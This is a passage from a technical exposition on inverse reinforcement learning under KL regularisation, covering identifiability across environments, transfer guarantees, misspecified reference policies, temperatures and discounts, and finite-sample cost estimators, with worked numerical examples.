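The second-smallest singular value can be misleading, however. For the full swap, the singular values are 2.37, 1.27, 0.20 and 0. The 0.20 belongs to the direction in which one value function rises by a constant and the other falls by the same constant. An error in that direction only adds a constant to the inferred cost, which is harmless, so the relevant value is 1.27. At p = 0.01, the values are 2.69, 0.20, 0.011 and 0, and errors in the direction belonging to 0.011 are the harmful ones. An observer should therefore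 check which direction a small singular value belongs to before treating it as a problem.

The observer usually has to estimate the transition law, so errors in that estimate matter too. Rolland and colleagues show that if each action's estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one in spectral norm (the most a matrix can stretch a unit vector), the true environments pass the rank test whenever the second-smallest singular value of the test's matrix, computed from the estimates, exceeds ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor. In the two rooms that threshold is 1.8ε. At p = 0.01, the observer would have to know the transition matrices to within about 0.006, which is smaller than the difference between the two environments.

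*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) contains an example in which the inferred cost is the exact opposite of the true one. There are two states, and the agent incurs a cost of 1 for each step in the bad one. In the first environment, the next state is bad with probability 75% whatever the agent does. In the second, the probability is 25%, except that one action in the bad state makes it very slightly higher. The pair passes the rank test. But if the increase is 0.01 and the temperature is 1, the agent avoids the worse action 50.2% of the time, and an agent with the reversed cost would avoid it 49.8% of the time. It would take about 200,000 recorded choices in the bad state for the observed frequency to differ from one half by two standard errors. In a third environment, where the agent can choose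 to remain in the good state, an agent with the true cost would remain there 66% of the time, and one with the reversed cost would do so 36% of the time.

Their remedy is to measure the *principal angles* between the two sets of shaping terms: the angle between the closest directions in the two sets, then between the next closest at right angles to those, and so on. Constants belong to both sets, so the first angle is always zero. The second is zero exactly when the rank test fails, and the larger it is, the more comfortably the pair passes. It is 56° for the full swap and half a degree at p = 0.01. This measure sets the constants aside from the start, so it avoids the trouble with the harmless singular value.

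### Predicting behaviour in a third environment

Predicting behaviour in one particular new environment may not require knowing the full cost. Rolland and colleagues show that all costs compatible with the first two policies lead to the same prediction for a third environment if and only if observing a policy there would not narrow down the costs any further. Equivalently, adding the third environment to the matrix must raise the rank by exactly n. The model firm meets this condition: its behaviour at a volatility of 0.6 is predictable from its policies at 0.02 and 0.04, even though those policies do not identify its cost.

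A cost fitted in one environment is not, in general, safe to use even in nearby ones. By the 2023 transfer theorem of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, the compatible costs give the same behaviour for all nearby transition laws and all limits on side costs only if they differ by a constant. The proof shows that there are two transition laws, arbitrarily close to the observed one, such that only the true cost, plus a constant, gives the right behaviour under both. If there is more than one state and the cost is unrestricted, observing a single environment is therefore never enough to guarantee that a fitted cost will transfer.

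The successful predictions for the wind and the firm are consistent with this, because the nearby laws include some under which the agent slightly influences the wind, and under those laws the compatible costs would lead to different predictions.

The theorem concerns exact agreement, and near agreement is easier to get. In the 2024 paper, a cost is *ε-transferable* to a set of transition laws if, for every law in the set, the policy optimal for that cost comes within ε of the best possible total under the true cost. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove two such guarantees. With two or more experts in sufficiently different environments, a cost that makes all of them nearly optimal transfers to any transition law. With one expert, such a cost transfers to small changes in the law.

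The two rooms show how the second guarantee fits with the earlier theorem. At p = 0.01, the cost on time in L predicts that the agent chooses "move" in L 79.7% of the time. The log-ratio cost predicts 80.0%, and the cost under which staying is free predicts 82.7%. These predictions differ, as the theorem requires, but by far less than after the full swap. The differences also depend on the size of the potential, so a guarantee needs a bound on the costs under consideration, which the 2024 paper assumes.

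### Choosing which environment to observe next

When demonstrations are hard to collect and the environment is easy to change, the observer should choose the changes deliberately. A robotics laboratory can alter the friction of an object in a minute, but each demonstration requires a skilled operator. In the two rooms, the error in the inferred difference is proportional to 1/p, so an observer who picks p = 0.01 instead of the full swap needs roughly 10,000 times as many recorded decisions for the same accuracy.

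Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a procedure for costs built from known features. The information an environment provides about the feature weights is the curvature of the soft value, which is the second derivative that appeared earlier. A few demonstrations are enough to reveal the weights in directions where the curvature is large, but no number of demonstrations in that environment will reveal them in directions where it is zero, as it is for shaping terms.

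The procedure has two phases. In the first, the observer knows too little about the weights to calculate the curvatures, so it requests demonstrations from each available environment in turn. Once the estimate is good enough, the observer adds up the information collected so far and scores each environment by how much information it offers in the directions that are still poorly measured. It requests the next demonstration from the environment with the highest score. The score also bounds the loss from using the current estimate in that environment, so the observer always chooses the environment where the estimate could cause the largest loss.

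Villin and colleagues prove that after n rounds the worst loss over the available environments shrinks like 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments. Some error may remain permanently in other environments, because the available ones may not reveal the weights that matter there. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than its rivals, which included an earlier method by Buening and colleagues that designs environments adaptively but has no guarantees. The proof requires a long first phase, whose minimum length grows with the fourth power of the task's length, but a much shorter one worked well in practice.

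### Acting while the cost is still ambiguous

Sometimes no second environment is available before a decision is due. Suppose an assistant has watched the agent in the original two rooms, the actions in L have now been swapped, and the assistant must act on the agent's behalf. Write Δ for the unknown v(L) − v(R). If the assistant starts in state s₀, its expected total under any compatible cost is

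v(s₀) + (total log-ratio cost and KL charges) + 0.9Δ × (discounted number of "move" choices in L − discounted number of "stay" choices in L).

Once the starting value is set aside, only the last term depends on Δ. An assistant that tosses a coin in L makes this term zero. Its best policy in R is then to stay 84% of the time, and its total starting from L is v(L) + 0.82. So the agent ends up only 0.82 worse off than before the swap, whichever compatible cost is the true one.

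If the true cost is 1.54 per step in L, the hedged policy has a total cost of 7.1, compared with 6.2 for an informed assistant and 11.3 for one that uses the log-ratio cost. The coin toss works because it sends the agent to each room with equal probability under both transition laws. In general, if a policy in the new environment visits states and actions exactly as often as some policy would have in the old one, the observer already knows how its total compares with others from the same start.

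Such a policy may not exist, and if it does, it may be a poor one. For example, if staying were free, the coin toss would miss most of the reductions that an informed assistant could get by choosing "move" in L. Hedging limits how high the cost can go, but it doesn't limit how much better an informed assistant could have done. If the assistant can rule out extreme values of Δ, it can accept some risk from the remaining values in return for a lower expected total.

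## Errors from a wrong reference policy, temperature or discount

Every inference so far has assumed that we know the agent's reference policy, temperature and discount factor. The inferred cost depends on all three. In the two rooms, if the cost depends only on the state, the extra cost of a step in L is

c(L) − c(R) = (β/γ) × (log-odds of heading for R under the policy − the same log-odds under the reference).

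With β = 1, γ = 0.9 and a uniform reference, this is 1.386/0.9 = 1.540. An analyst who takes β to be 2 gets 3.08, and one who takes γ to be 0.5 gets 2.77. If the analyst believes that the reference policy heads for R with probability 0.8, the result is zero. With a reference probability of 0.9, it is −0.90, and the agent seems to prefer L. Each set of assumptions fits the same behaviour perfectly.

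### Habit and preference

The KL charge is the expected value of β log π − β log π0, so we can move the reference policy next to the cost. The agent then minimises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( c(sₜ,aₜ) − β log π0(aₜ|sₜ) + β log π(aₜ|sₜ) ) ].

The cost and the reference affect behaviour only through the combination c − β log π0. In a single decision, halving an action's reference probability relative to the alternatives has the same effect as adding β log 2 to its cost. If β and the reference stay the same across environments, we cannot separate the cost from the reference by observing behaviour, however many environments we observe.

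In the extreme case, the agent has no costs (c = 0) and the observed policy π is its own reference. Following π then incurs no cost and no KL penalty, while any policy that departs from π in a state it reaches incurs a positive penalty. So π is optimal, whatever it is. A driver who stops on three low evenings out of four may dread being stuck at the roadside, or may have no costs and a reference policy of stopping that often.

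We can go further and start from any cost we like. For a given c and π, solve

V(s) = β log Σₐ π(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β), where Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + γE[V(s')].

This equation has one solution, for the same reason that the ordinary soft Bellman equation does. The policy π is then optimal for c under the reference π0(a|s) = π(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β). Suppose the two-room agent dislikes R by 1.54 per step. It will still head for R 80% of the time if its reference policy does so 94% of the time. On this account, its dislike of R only partly offsets the reference policy's strong tendency to go there.

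### Errors that rescale the cost and errors that distort it

A wrong temperature is the least harmful of these errors. Doubling β doubles every cost in the compatible set, and an agent with twice the costs and twice the temperature behaves as before in every environment. Predictions therefore stay correct as long as the analyst keeps using the same wrong β. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the entropy-regularised model still ranks all policies correctly when its temperature is wrong, but that no other kind of error is guaranteed to preserve this ranking.

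The error becomes serious when the analyst combines the inferred cost with an amount in real units. In the earlier example, the anchor is the known cost of staying, which is 1.54 in L and zero in R. With the right temperature, the inferred cost of moving equals the cost of staying in each room. With β = 2, the inferred cost of moving is −12.3 in L and 13.9 in R, because the behavioural part doubles while the anchor keeps its true size, which puts the two on different scales.

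A wrong reference changes the relative sizes of the costs and can change their signs. If the analyst uses π0' in place of π0, the inferred cost of each action is off by β log(π0'(a|s)/π0(a|s)), apart from shaping. Actions that the agent takes out of habit appear less costly than they are. This reversed the conclusion about the driver with a habit of driving on, and even a small error will reverse a conclusion when preferences are weak.

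If the analyst uses a wrong discount factor γ', the inferred cost is off by (γ − γ')E[V(s')], again apart from shaping. An analyst who underestimates the agent's patience mistakes its concern about the future for a dislike of the present action. If the cost depends only on the state, the error for each state is (γ/γ' − 1)V(s). In the two-room example, this error happens to look like rescaling, because the rooms differ in value by exactly as much as they differ in cost. In a longer corridor, the analyst would infer a false cost for a pleasant room next to a bad one.

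Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show how large the error from a wrong discount factor can be. In their example, an agent can go from a first state to a last one directly or through a middle state. Suppose we lower the cost of entering the middle state by γx and raise the cost of leaving it by x, where γ is the agent's discount factor. This is potential shaping. The two changes cancel for the agent, so we cannot detect them from its behaviour. With a slightly different discount factor they no longer cancel, and the route through the middle state becomes cheaper or more expensive. If the two factors are 0.90 and 0.89 and x is 1,000, the cost of that route changes by 10, which could easily decide the route.

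They measure the error on a scale from zero, where two costs rank all policies the same way, to one, where the rankings are opposite. A value of one half means roughly that the costs are unrelated. They prove that, for any two different discount factors, however close, and any environment where actions matter, no upper bound on the error below one half can be guaranteed. The same holds for a wrong transition law. In that case, the cost of one outcome can be raised and that of another lowered so that the changes cancel on average. An agent that knows the transition probabilities is indifferent to these changes, but they no longer cancel once the probabilities change.

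These are worst cases over all possible costs, including ones with enormous loans. An analyst who commits to a state-only cost in the two rooms and uses 0.89 instead of 0.90 gets 1.558 instead of 1.540. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the costs may remove some of their negative results, but point out that the true cost must then lie in the restricted class. So the theorems are best read as a warning about flexible models, in which the fitting procedure can choose a cost with a large loan hidden in it.

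### Agents whose discounting is not exponential

There may be no correct γ, because *hyperbolic* discounting, where a cost t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt), often fits experiments on people and other animals better than exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, work out what can be inferred from behaviour in that case.

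In their example, a gym membership costs 1, exercising at the next step costs 16, and the step after that brings a benefit of 30. Going home is free at any point. With k = 1, the whole plan costs 1 + 16/2 − 30/3 = −1 at the start, so it beats going home. Once the person has the membership, exercising costs 16 − 30/2 = 1, so going home is better. Only exponential discounting rules out reversals like this.

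The person's behaviour depends on how they handle the reversal. A *resolute* agent sticks to the original plan and exercises. A *naive* agent buys the membership and then goes home, while a *sophisticated* agent foresees this and never buys. An analyst who assumes exponential discounting and watches the naive agent must conclude that buying a membership costs nothing or is enjoyable in itself.

An assistant that knows a person's true discount function may still be unable to infer their costs well enough to help them. For the naive and sophisticated agents, with random choice added, Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour determines the cost up to an adapted form of potential shaping, which has no simple formula. They mostly consider tasks that always end, because hyperbolic weights add up to infinity. An assistant might reasonably help someone who keeps buying memberships by acting on that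 person's costs with consistent, exponential discounting. But unless the assistant's discount for the first step equals the person's, every cost has an alternative that explains the person's behaviour equally well and gives the assistant different optimal policies. This holds in any such task where the agent's choices affect where it goes next. Even if the first-step discounts match, the inference still fails in some environments when later weights differ.

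### A different penalty

Using the KL divergence as the penalty is itself an assumption. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare two penalties in a single decision between actions with rewards of 0 and 2. Under entropy regularisation, the agent chooses them with probabilities 0.12 and 0.88. If the penalty is instead half the sum of the squared probabilities, the agent always chooses the action with reward 2. An observer can recover the reward difference of 2 from the first policy, but can learn from the second only that the rejected action is worse by at least 1, because any difference of 1 or more produces the same behaviour.

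The steepness of the penalty near zero probability determines whether an agent ever drops an action entirely. The KL penalty is infinitely steep there, so a KL-regularised agent never drops an allowed action. The slope of p²/2 goes to zero, so a large enough finite cost makes the agent drop the action. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that every allowed action stays in use if the penalty is differentiable inside the set of distributions and its gradient grows without limit at the edge. Entropy and KL divergence meet this condition, but the squared norm and the closely related sparse Tsallis entropy do not. Some researchers choose sparse Tsallis entropy because it makes the agent drop poor actions.

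Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a counterpart of the log-ratio cost for any strongly convex penalty Ω. With Ω'(a) for the derivative with respect to the probability of action a, it is

c(s,a) = −Ω'(a) + Σ_b π(b|s) Ω'(b) − Ω(π).

For the KL penalty, this formula reduces to −β log(π/π0). For the squared norm and the policy (0, 1), it gives a cost difference of 1, the smallest that would make the agent stop taking the worse action. The formula always returns a cost that fits the policy, but for actions the policy never takes, that cost is only a lower bound.

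Using the wrong penalty also distorts the inferred costs of actions the agent still takes. If the squared-norm agent takes the better of two actions 75% of the time, the true cost difference is 0.5, but the entropy formula gives log 3, or 1.10.

A subtler error is to assume the *Boltzmann-rational* model, which is common in the literature. This model also makes an action's probability proportional to exp(−Q/β), but its Q assumes that all later choices are perfect and penalty-free. Suppose an agent with β = 1, a uniform reference and no discounting can take a corridor that costs 1 or enter a hall with four doors, of which one is free and the others cost 10. A Boltzmann-rational agent assigns the hall a cost of 0 and enters it 73% of the time. A KL-regularised agent would incur a KL penalty of log 4, about 1.39, for reliably picking the free door, so it takes the corridor 60% of the time. An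 analyst who applied the Boltzmann model to the KL-regularised agent would wrongly infer that the corridor is better even for someone who could pick doors without a penalty.

Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann model recovers the right optimal policies exactly when the agent assigns every action a nonzero probability and its best actions the highest probability. A KL-regularised agent can violate the second condition, as in the hall example.

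### Can simplicity settle it?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an analyst who assumes nothing about an agent can't infer its reward by choosing the simplest explanation. They describe a person as a reward function paired with a *planner*, which is any rule that turns rewards into a policy and so contains all the person's biases. Without restrictions on the planner, every reward fits every policy, because for any reward some planner produces that policy. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help. If an assistant has to act without knowing which reward is right, its regret could turn out to be at least half the worst possible, whatever it does.

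A preference for simple pairs is the obvious remedy. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair, and then construct three absurd pairs from the policy itself:

- a planner that ignores rewards and follows the policy, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that considers only the present step, with a reward for doing whatever the policy does
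- a planner that seeks the *lowest* immediate reward, with the previous reward negated.

Each of these pairs takes only a few lines of code beyond the policy. Any pair that fits has to generate the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than these. Negating both the reward and the planner's response to it also turns a sensible explanation into one of almost equal length with the opposite preferences.

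The KL-regularised model also has versions of these pairs. The agent with no costs corresponds to the planner that ignores rewards, and the log-ratio cost corresponds to the planner that considers only the present step. The negated pair appears if we allow negative temperatures, since changing the sign of both β and the cost does not change the policy. Requiring β to be positive is therefore a substantive assumption that the agent is trying to lower its costs.

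To complete the argument, Armstrong and Mindermann need the sensible explanation to be longer than the absurd ones. They point to the detail it has to contain, such as how strongly irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate compared with wine, and to disagreement between cultures about what counts as rational. They present this step as a conjecture, and it is the weak step in the argument. It shows that a sensible explanation is complicated, but not that it is longer than the shortest program that produces the behaviour. If people act by pursuing goals with a faulty planner, that program may already contain the goals and the planner. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, because each has to add something to the program.

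A critic can also object that the argument proves too much. One could replace physics with the "law" that the recorded history of the universe happens, plus empty starting conditions. This adds little to the shortest description of that history, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. The objection has force against the first two absurd pairs. It has less force against the negated pair, because those two candidates differ by only a few symbols and the choice of programming language could decide which is shorter. An assistant that picked the wrong candidate would work against the person at every step.

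Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an analyst needs *normative assumptions* about what people plausibly want or what counts as reasonable planning, and cannot infer them from behaviour. Evidence about how the agent decides might help. In their example, Alice calls a bet at poker with a strong hand. She may want the money and be judging by the odds, or she may want Bob to win and be judging by how confident he looks. She acts the same way in both cases, but we could tell them apart from the steps of her reasoning if we could work out what those steps refer to.

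### Measuring the agent before inferring its costs

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) treats the discount factor, the reference policy and the weight on the KL penalty as parameters of the agent, alongside what it values. The analyst decides which parameters to impose and which to learn from behaviour. An analyst with some control over the agent's situation can learn several parameters that they would otherwise have to guess.

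The most direct way to find the reference policy is to observe the agent in a neutral task, where every option costs the same and leads to the same future, so the agent follows its reference. The last step before a deadline is neutral in this sense if costs depend only on the state and nothing follows that step. In the two rooms, 400 neutral choices would give the log-odds of a uniform reference with a standard error of 0.1, and so the inferred cost to within about 0.11. However, the analyst has to judge that the task is neutral, which already requires knowing something about the agent's costs. The reference must also carry over to the real task. With a language model, the analyst can usually compute the reference probabilities exactly but still has to decide which earlier version of the model is the reference.

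An analyst can find β by changing the cost of one option by a known amount. In the earlier example with two pumps, the driver uses the near one twice as often as the far one. If a four-minute queue at the far pump raises the near pump's share from 67% to 84%, the log-odds have risen by 1, so β is four minutes. The reference policy and the unknown cost difference are the same before and after, so they cancel. A second queue of a different length tests whether the penalty is KL, because equal steps in cost then produce equal steps in the log-odds, whereas under a squared-norm penalty they produce equal steps in the probability until it reaches one.

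Delaying a known charge reveals the discount factor. A charge at the next step shifts the log-odds γ times as much as the same charge now. Delaying it one more step should shrink the effect by the same factor again. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the effect would shrink to a half and then a third of its undelayed size.

For each set of assumptions, the table gives the predicted probability of heading for R in the two rooms. Every row fits the original 80%. The known charges apply once, either for heading for L now or for being in L at the next step.

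| Analyst's assumptions | Cost of L doubled | Charge of 1 now | Charge of 1 at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, γ = 0.9, uniform reference | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| β = 2 | 94% | 87% | 86% |
| γ = 0.5 | 94% | 92% | 87% |
| Reference heads for R 60% of the time | 91% | 92% | 91% |
| Reference heads for R 80% of the time | 80% | 92% | 91% |

Doubling the agent's own costs reveals a wrong reference policy, because the agent's habits stay the same when the costs double. This experiment can't identify β or γ, which require adding a cost of known size. Both kinds of experiment assume that the agent would rather avoid the added cost, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind.

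The last check is to fit the cost in some environments and predict behaviour in a held-out one, which requires the analyst to specify the reference policy there first. Suppose the two-room agent has no costs and a habit of choosing "move" in L. After the actions in L are swapped, it will keep choosing "move" and so remain in L 80% of the time. If its habit is instead to go to R by whichever action leads there, it will behave the same as an agent that dislikes L. The swap therefore distinguishes the first habit from a dislike of L, but not the second. It would not reveal a wrong β or γ either, because both errors cancel out of the prediction. A held-out environment tests only the assumptions that affect predictions there, so the analyst should choose one where the rival explanations predict different behaviour.

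## Estimating the cost from finite data

Most of the calculations so far used exact action probabilities. A real observer must estimate these from finite data, and the inversion formula turns every error in the estimates into an error in the inferred cost.

In the simplest procedure, the observer first estimates the policy π̂, either by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state or by training a classifier to predict the action from the state. The observer then solves for the value function that meets some extra condition, such as a known cost for one action, and substitutes it and π̂ into the inversion formula.

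### Why the costs of avoided actions are the least certain

Suppose the agent visits a state n times and takes some action there with probability p. The observed frequency of that action, π̂, has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). The derivative of the logarithm at p is 1/p, so the standard error of log π̂ is about √((1−p)/(np)).

With 1,000 visits, the standard error of the estimated log-probability is 0.03 for an action the agent takes half the time and 0.31 for one it takes 1% of the time. At the driver's temperature of four minutes, these correspond to errors of 0.13 and 1.3 minutes in the estimated cost. The observer would need 99,000 visits to measure the rare action as accurately as 1,000 visits measure the common one. The agent rarely takes actions that are much worse than the alternatives, so the record contains the least information about them.

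An action with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 visits. If it never appears, the formula gives it an infinite cost. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* suggests clipping, which replaces every estimated probability below some floor with the floor. This keeps the cost estimates finite but also caps them. With a floor of 1%, the driver's log-ratio cost could not exceed 15.6 minutes, so margins of twenty and forty minutes would look the same.

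Solving for the value function can magnify the errors. In the two-room example, with 1,000 visits to each room, the log-ratio cost of moving out of L has a standard error of 0.016. If the observer assumes that staying has zero cost, the inferred cost of the same move is −13.86, with a standard error of 0.66. Solving for the value function multiplies any error in the log-probability of staying by 1/(1−γ), which is ten here, just as it would multiply an error in the assumed cost of staying.

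### Classification, then regressions

In a large state space, an observer sees most states once or never, so counting does not work, and the transition law may be unknown too. The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, called GenPQR, needs only standard supervised learning. It accepts any normalisation that fixes the average cost in each state at g(s) under a chosen distribution μ over actions. A classifier supplies the estimated log-ratio cost ℓ̂. The observer then looks for the function F that satisfies

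F(s,a) = ℓ̂(s,a) − g(s) + γE[ Σ_b μ(b|s') F(s',b) ],

and the estimated cost is ĉ(s,a) = F(s,a) − Σ_b μ(b|s)F(s,b) + g(s).

To find F, the observer starts with zero everywhere and computes the right-hand side for each recorded step from s to s', using s' as the next state. The observer then fits a regression that predicts these numbers from s and a, takes the fitted function as the new F, and repeats. The regression averages over next states, so the observer never has to estimate the transition law. If the regressions are exact, each round multiplies the remaining error by γ. At γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce it to 1% of its original size.

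Repeated regression can also diverge. Kang gives an example with two states, where the first always leads to the second and the second to itself. All costs are zero and γ is 0.99. The observer models the value as θ in the first state and 2θ in the second, and 99% of the data come from the first state. The model can represent the correct values, with θ = 0. But from any other starting point, the target in both states is 1.98θ, and the regression mostly fits the first state, so θ nearly doubles in every round.

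GenPQR's error bound contains a term for how badly the regression can represent its targets, which is the source of the error in this example. Another term, for errors in the estimated policy, grows like 1/√p, where p is the smallest action probability. The whole bound also grows with the square root of the largest ratio μ(a|s)/π(a|s). If the observer anchors the cost on an action that the agent takes 1% of the time, the bound is ten times looser than if the observer normalises with the agent's own policy, so the anchor should be an action the agent takes often.

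Simulations compared GenPQR with DeepPQR, a 2020 method that learns the value only from steps where the agent took the anchor action. Both methods used the same estimated policy. With 200 trajectories and a rare anchor action, the mean squared error was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a common anchor action, it was 0.60 for GenPQR and 0.70 for DeepPQR. When the number of actions rose to 40, DeepPQR's error exceeded 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

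A second dataset can supply the normalisation. In a test with 20 actions, the first dataset recorded the agent's actions without rewards, and the second recorded outcomes in each state without actions. When μ is the agent's own policy, the average outcome in a state gives g(s). With 5,000 trajectories of outcomes, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with an anchor and 2.25 for DeepPQR.

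### Least squares, and what the guarantee averages over

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (December 2025) studies the two-step procedure for estimating the least-squares cost, which is the compatible cost with the smallest mean square. The observer first fits a policy by maximum likelihood, optionally with a complexity penalty, among policies that give every action a probability of at least α. The observer then uses a projection to remove the part of the log-ratio cost that a shaping term can account for.

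Apart from logarithmic factors, the paper bounds the mean squared error of the result by a multiple of

β² × ( misfit of the policy class + τD/N ).

Here N is the number of recorded steps, D measures the size of the policy class, and τ is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps after which the agent's current state no longer helps predict its later state. Consecutive steps are correlated, so N steps carry only about as much information as N/τ independent ones.

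This bound depends on the floor α only through its logarithm, even though the errors for rare actions are large, because the mean weights each action by how often the agent takes it. The squared error of log π̂ is about (1−p)/(np), and multiplying by p leaves (1−p)/n. With 1,000 visits, an action with a probability of 1% therefore adds only about twice as much to the mean as one with a probability of 50%, although its log-probability is ten times less accurate. GenPQR's bound uses the same kind of average, so its factor of 1/√p may come from the method of proof. An estimated cost can satisfy either guarantee and still be badly wrong about the actions the agent avoids.

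The rate is slower if the observer knows only that the soft action values vary smoothly with a d-dimensional state. If these values have two bounded derivatives, the squared error falls like N^(−4/(4+d)). Halving the typical error takes 8 times as much data in two dimensions and 256 times as much in twelve. The paper proves a lower bound with the same exponent, so no estimator can achieve a faster rate without further assumptions.

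The projection requires the transition law. If the law is unknown, the paper approximates it with a fixed set of basis functions and updates two sets of estimates at different speeds. The fast estimates track averages over transitions, and the slow ones use those averages to find the value function.

### Fitting the cost by maximum likelihood

A two-step estimator takes the estimated policy as given, however noisy it is. Zeng and colleagues warn that this can cause substantial bias in small samples. The alternative is to search for the cost whose optimal policy makes the recorded actions most probable.

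John Rust's 1987 nested fixed-point algorithm does this with two loops. For each candidate cost, the inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation to get a policy, which gives the probability of the recorded actions. The outer loop then adjusts the cost. Kang considers this the right approach statistically, but it requires the transition law and a great deal of computation. A grid with ten points in each of six dimensions has a million states, and the inner loop must sweep through all of them many times for each candidate cost.

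Zeng and colleagues interleave the loops, so each round improves the policy once and then adjusts the cost once. To adjust the cost, the algorithm simulates a trajectory with the current policy, compares it with a recorded one, and raises the cost of any feature that the simulated agent accumulated more of. They prove that over K rounds, the average squared gradient falls like 1/√K, apart from the error in estimating the soft action values. A zero gradient guarantees the best fit when the cost is a weighted sum of known features, because their objective is then concave, but not in general.

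### Fitting the cost-to-go

The inner loop is unnecessary if the observer estimates a different quantity. Garrabe, Jesawada and colleagues (2023), in *On Convex Data-Driven Inverse Optimal Control for Nonlinear, Non-stationary and Stochastic Systems*, consider an agent with a fixed number of steps, whose transition law P can be random and can change over time. The agent incurs a cost c(s') for each state it reaches. Its reference consists of a policy π0 and also a transition law P0, and it pays for divergence from both. At a temperature of 1, its optimal policy at each step is

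π(a|s) ∝ π0(a|s) exp( −KL(P‖P0 after a in s) − E[J(s')] ), where J(s') = c(s') + V(s').

V is the soft value of the remaining steps, and J is the *cost-to-go*. The agent can't change P, but it can favour actions after which the system behaves as the reference would. If P and P0 are the same, the KL term is zero and the usual formula remains.

Now suppose that J is a weighted sum of known features, J(s') = w·h(s'). Apart from a constant, the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices is

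Σₖ ( w·E[h(s')|sₖ,aₖ] + log Σₐ m(a|sₖ) exp( −w·E[h(s')|sₖ,a] ) ),

where m(a|s) is π0(a|s) multiplied by the exponential of minus the KL term. The first part is linear in the weights and the second is convex, so the whole is convex, even if the cost itself is a non-convex function of the state. The observer solves no Bellman equation during the fit, because J already includes V. OptV uses the same device for agents that choose their next state.

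The drawback is that J includes V as well as the cost c. J also changes from step to step, so the general method has separate weights for every step, and a single recorded choice can't determine a whole set of weights. The observer would need many runs of the same task, and would then have to subtract V, working back from the deadline. Garrabe and colleagues instead recover the cost from a greedy agent, which looks only one step ahead, so V is zero and J equals c. They used greedy agents in all their experiments, so they never had to separate present costs from later ones, which is the hardest part of the inverse problem.

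The first test, in 2023, was a simulated pendulum that the agent had to swing up and balance. The true cost was θ² + 0.01ω², where θ is the angle from upright and ω is the angular velocity. The reference was a lighter and shorter pendulum, with a controller that could balance it. Using |θ| and |ω| as features, the method recovered a cost of 6.09|θ| + 4.48|ω| from about 300 recorded steps. An agent with this cost also balanced the pendulum. That success is weak evidence that the cost is right, because the recovered cost gives a unit of velocity 74% as much weight as a unit of angle, compared with 1% in the true cost.

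Garrabe and colleagues then used a different pair of features and compared their method with two others over ten experiments. One was the maximum entropy method of Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, which Garrabe's team had to modify because a single pass of the original needed tens of billions of iterations. The other was a 2018 method by Zhou and colleagues that uses causal entropy over an infinite horizon. Garrabe's team normalised the true and recovered costs and measured the discrepancy as the KL divergence between them.

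| Method | Average time | Fastest and slowest | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrabe and colleagues | 40 seconds | 32 and 63 seconds | 0.0016 |
| Maximum entropy, modified | 28 minutes | 15 and 40 minutes | 0.124 |
| Causal entropy, infinite horizon | 25 minutes | 10 and 36 minutes | 0.0047 |

The competing methods are much slower because they have to solve the decision problem repeatedly. The discrepancies are harder to interpret. Normalising removes the overall scale of a cost, which can be inferred from behaviour when the temperature is known. One recovered cost assigns 1,878 to a pendulum hanging at rest, where the true cost is 9.9, and the discrepancy measure does not capture this difference in scale. The competing methods also assume a uniform reference and an agent that plans ahead, while the data came from a greedy agent with a non-uniform reference.

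The other experiments used small wheeled robots in an arena of three metres by two. In the first, the arena was empty and the true cost was half the squared distance to a destination in one corner. The observer had four recorded runs and used the squared distances to 15 points as features. Any weighted sum of these features is a single quadratic function of position, so many sets of weights describe the same cost and the individual weights mean little. In the second, the true cost also penalised closeness to obstacles and walls. The features were the squared distance to the destination and 15 bell-shaped bumps spread evenly over the arena. The largest weights were on the destination feature and on bumps corresponding to the obstacles.

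Robots using the recovered costs reached the destination from new starting positions and avoided any obstacles. These experiments did not test transfer to a new environment, because the arena, the obstacles, the robots' dynamics and the pendulum stayed the same. Zeng and colleagues tested transfer in their 2024 robot simulations, where agents using their inferred rewards did better in a new environment than agents using rewards from rival methods.

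### Comparing the record with the best attainable total

The problem can also be convex for an agent that plans ahead, if the observer keeps the cost as the unknown and changes the objective. For each candidate cost c, let V_c(s₀) be the lowest total that any policy can achieve, including the KL charges. The *min-max* method chooses the cost that minimises

(average recorded total of c) − V_c(s₀).

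The method is named after the inner optimisation over policies that gives V_c. V_c is the minimum over policies of totals that are each linear in c plus a constant, so it is concave. The recorded total is linear in c, so the recorded total minus V_c is convex. Zeng and colleagues use the discounted version of this objective.

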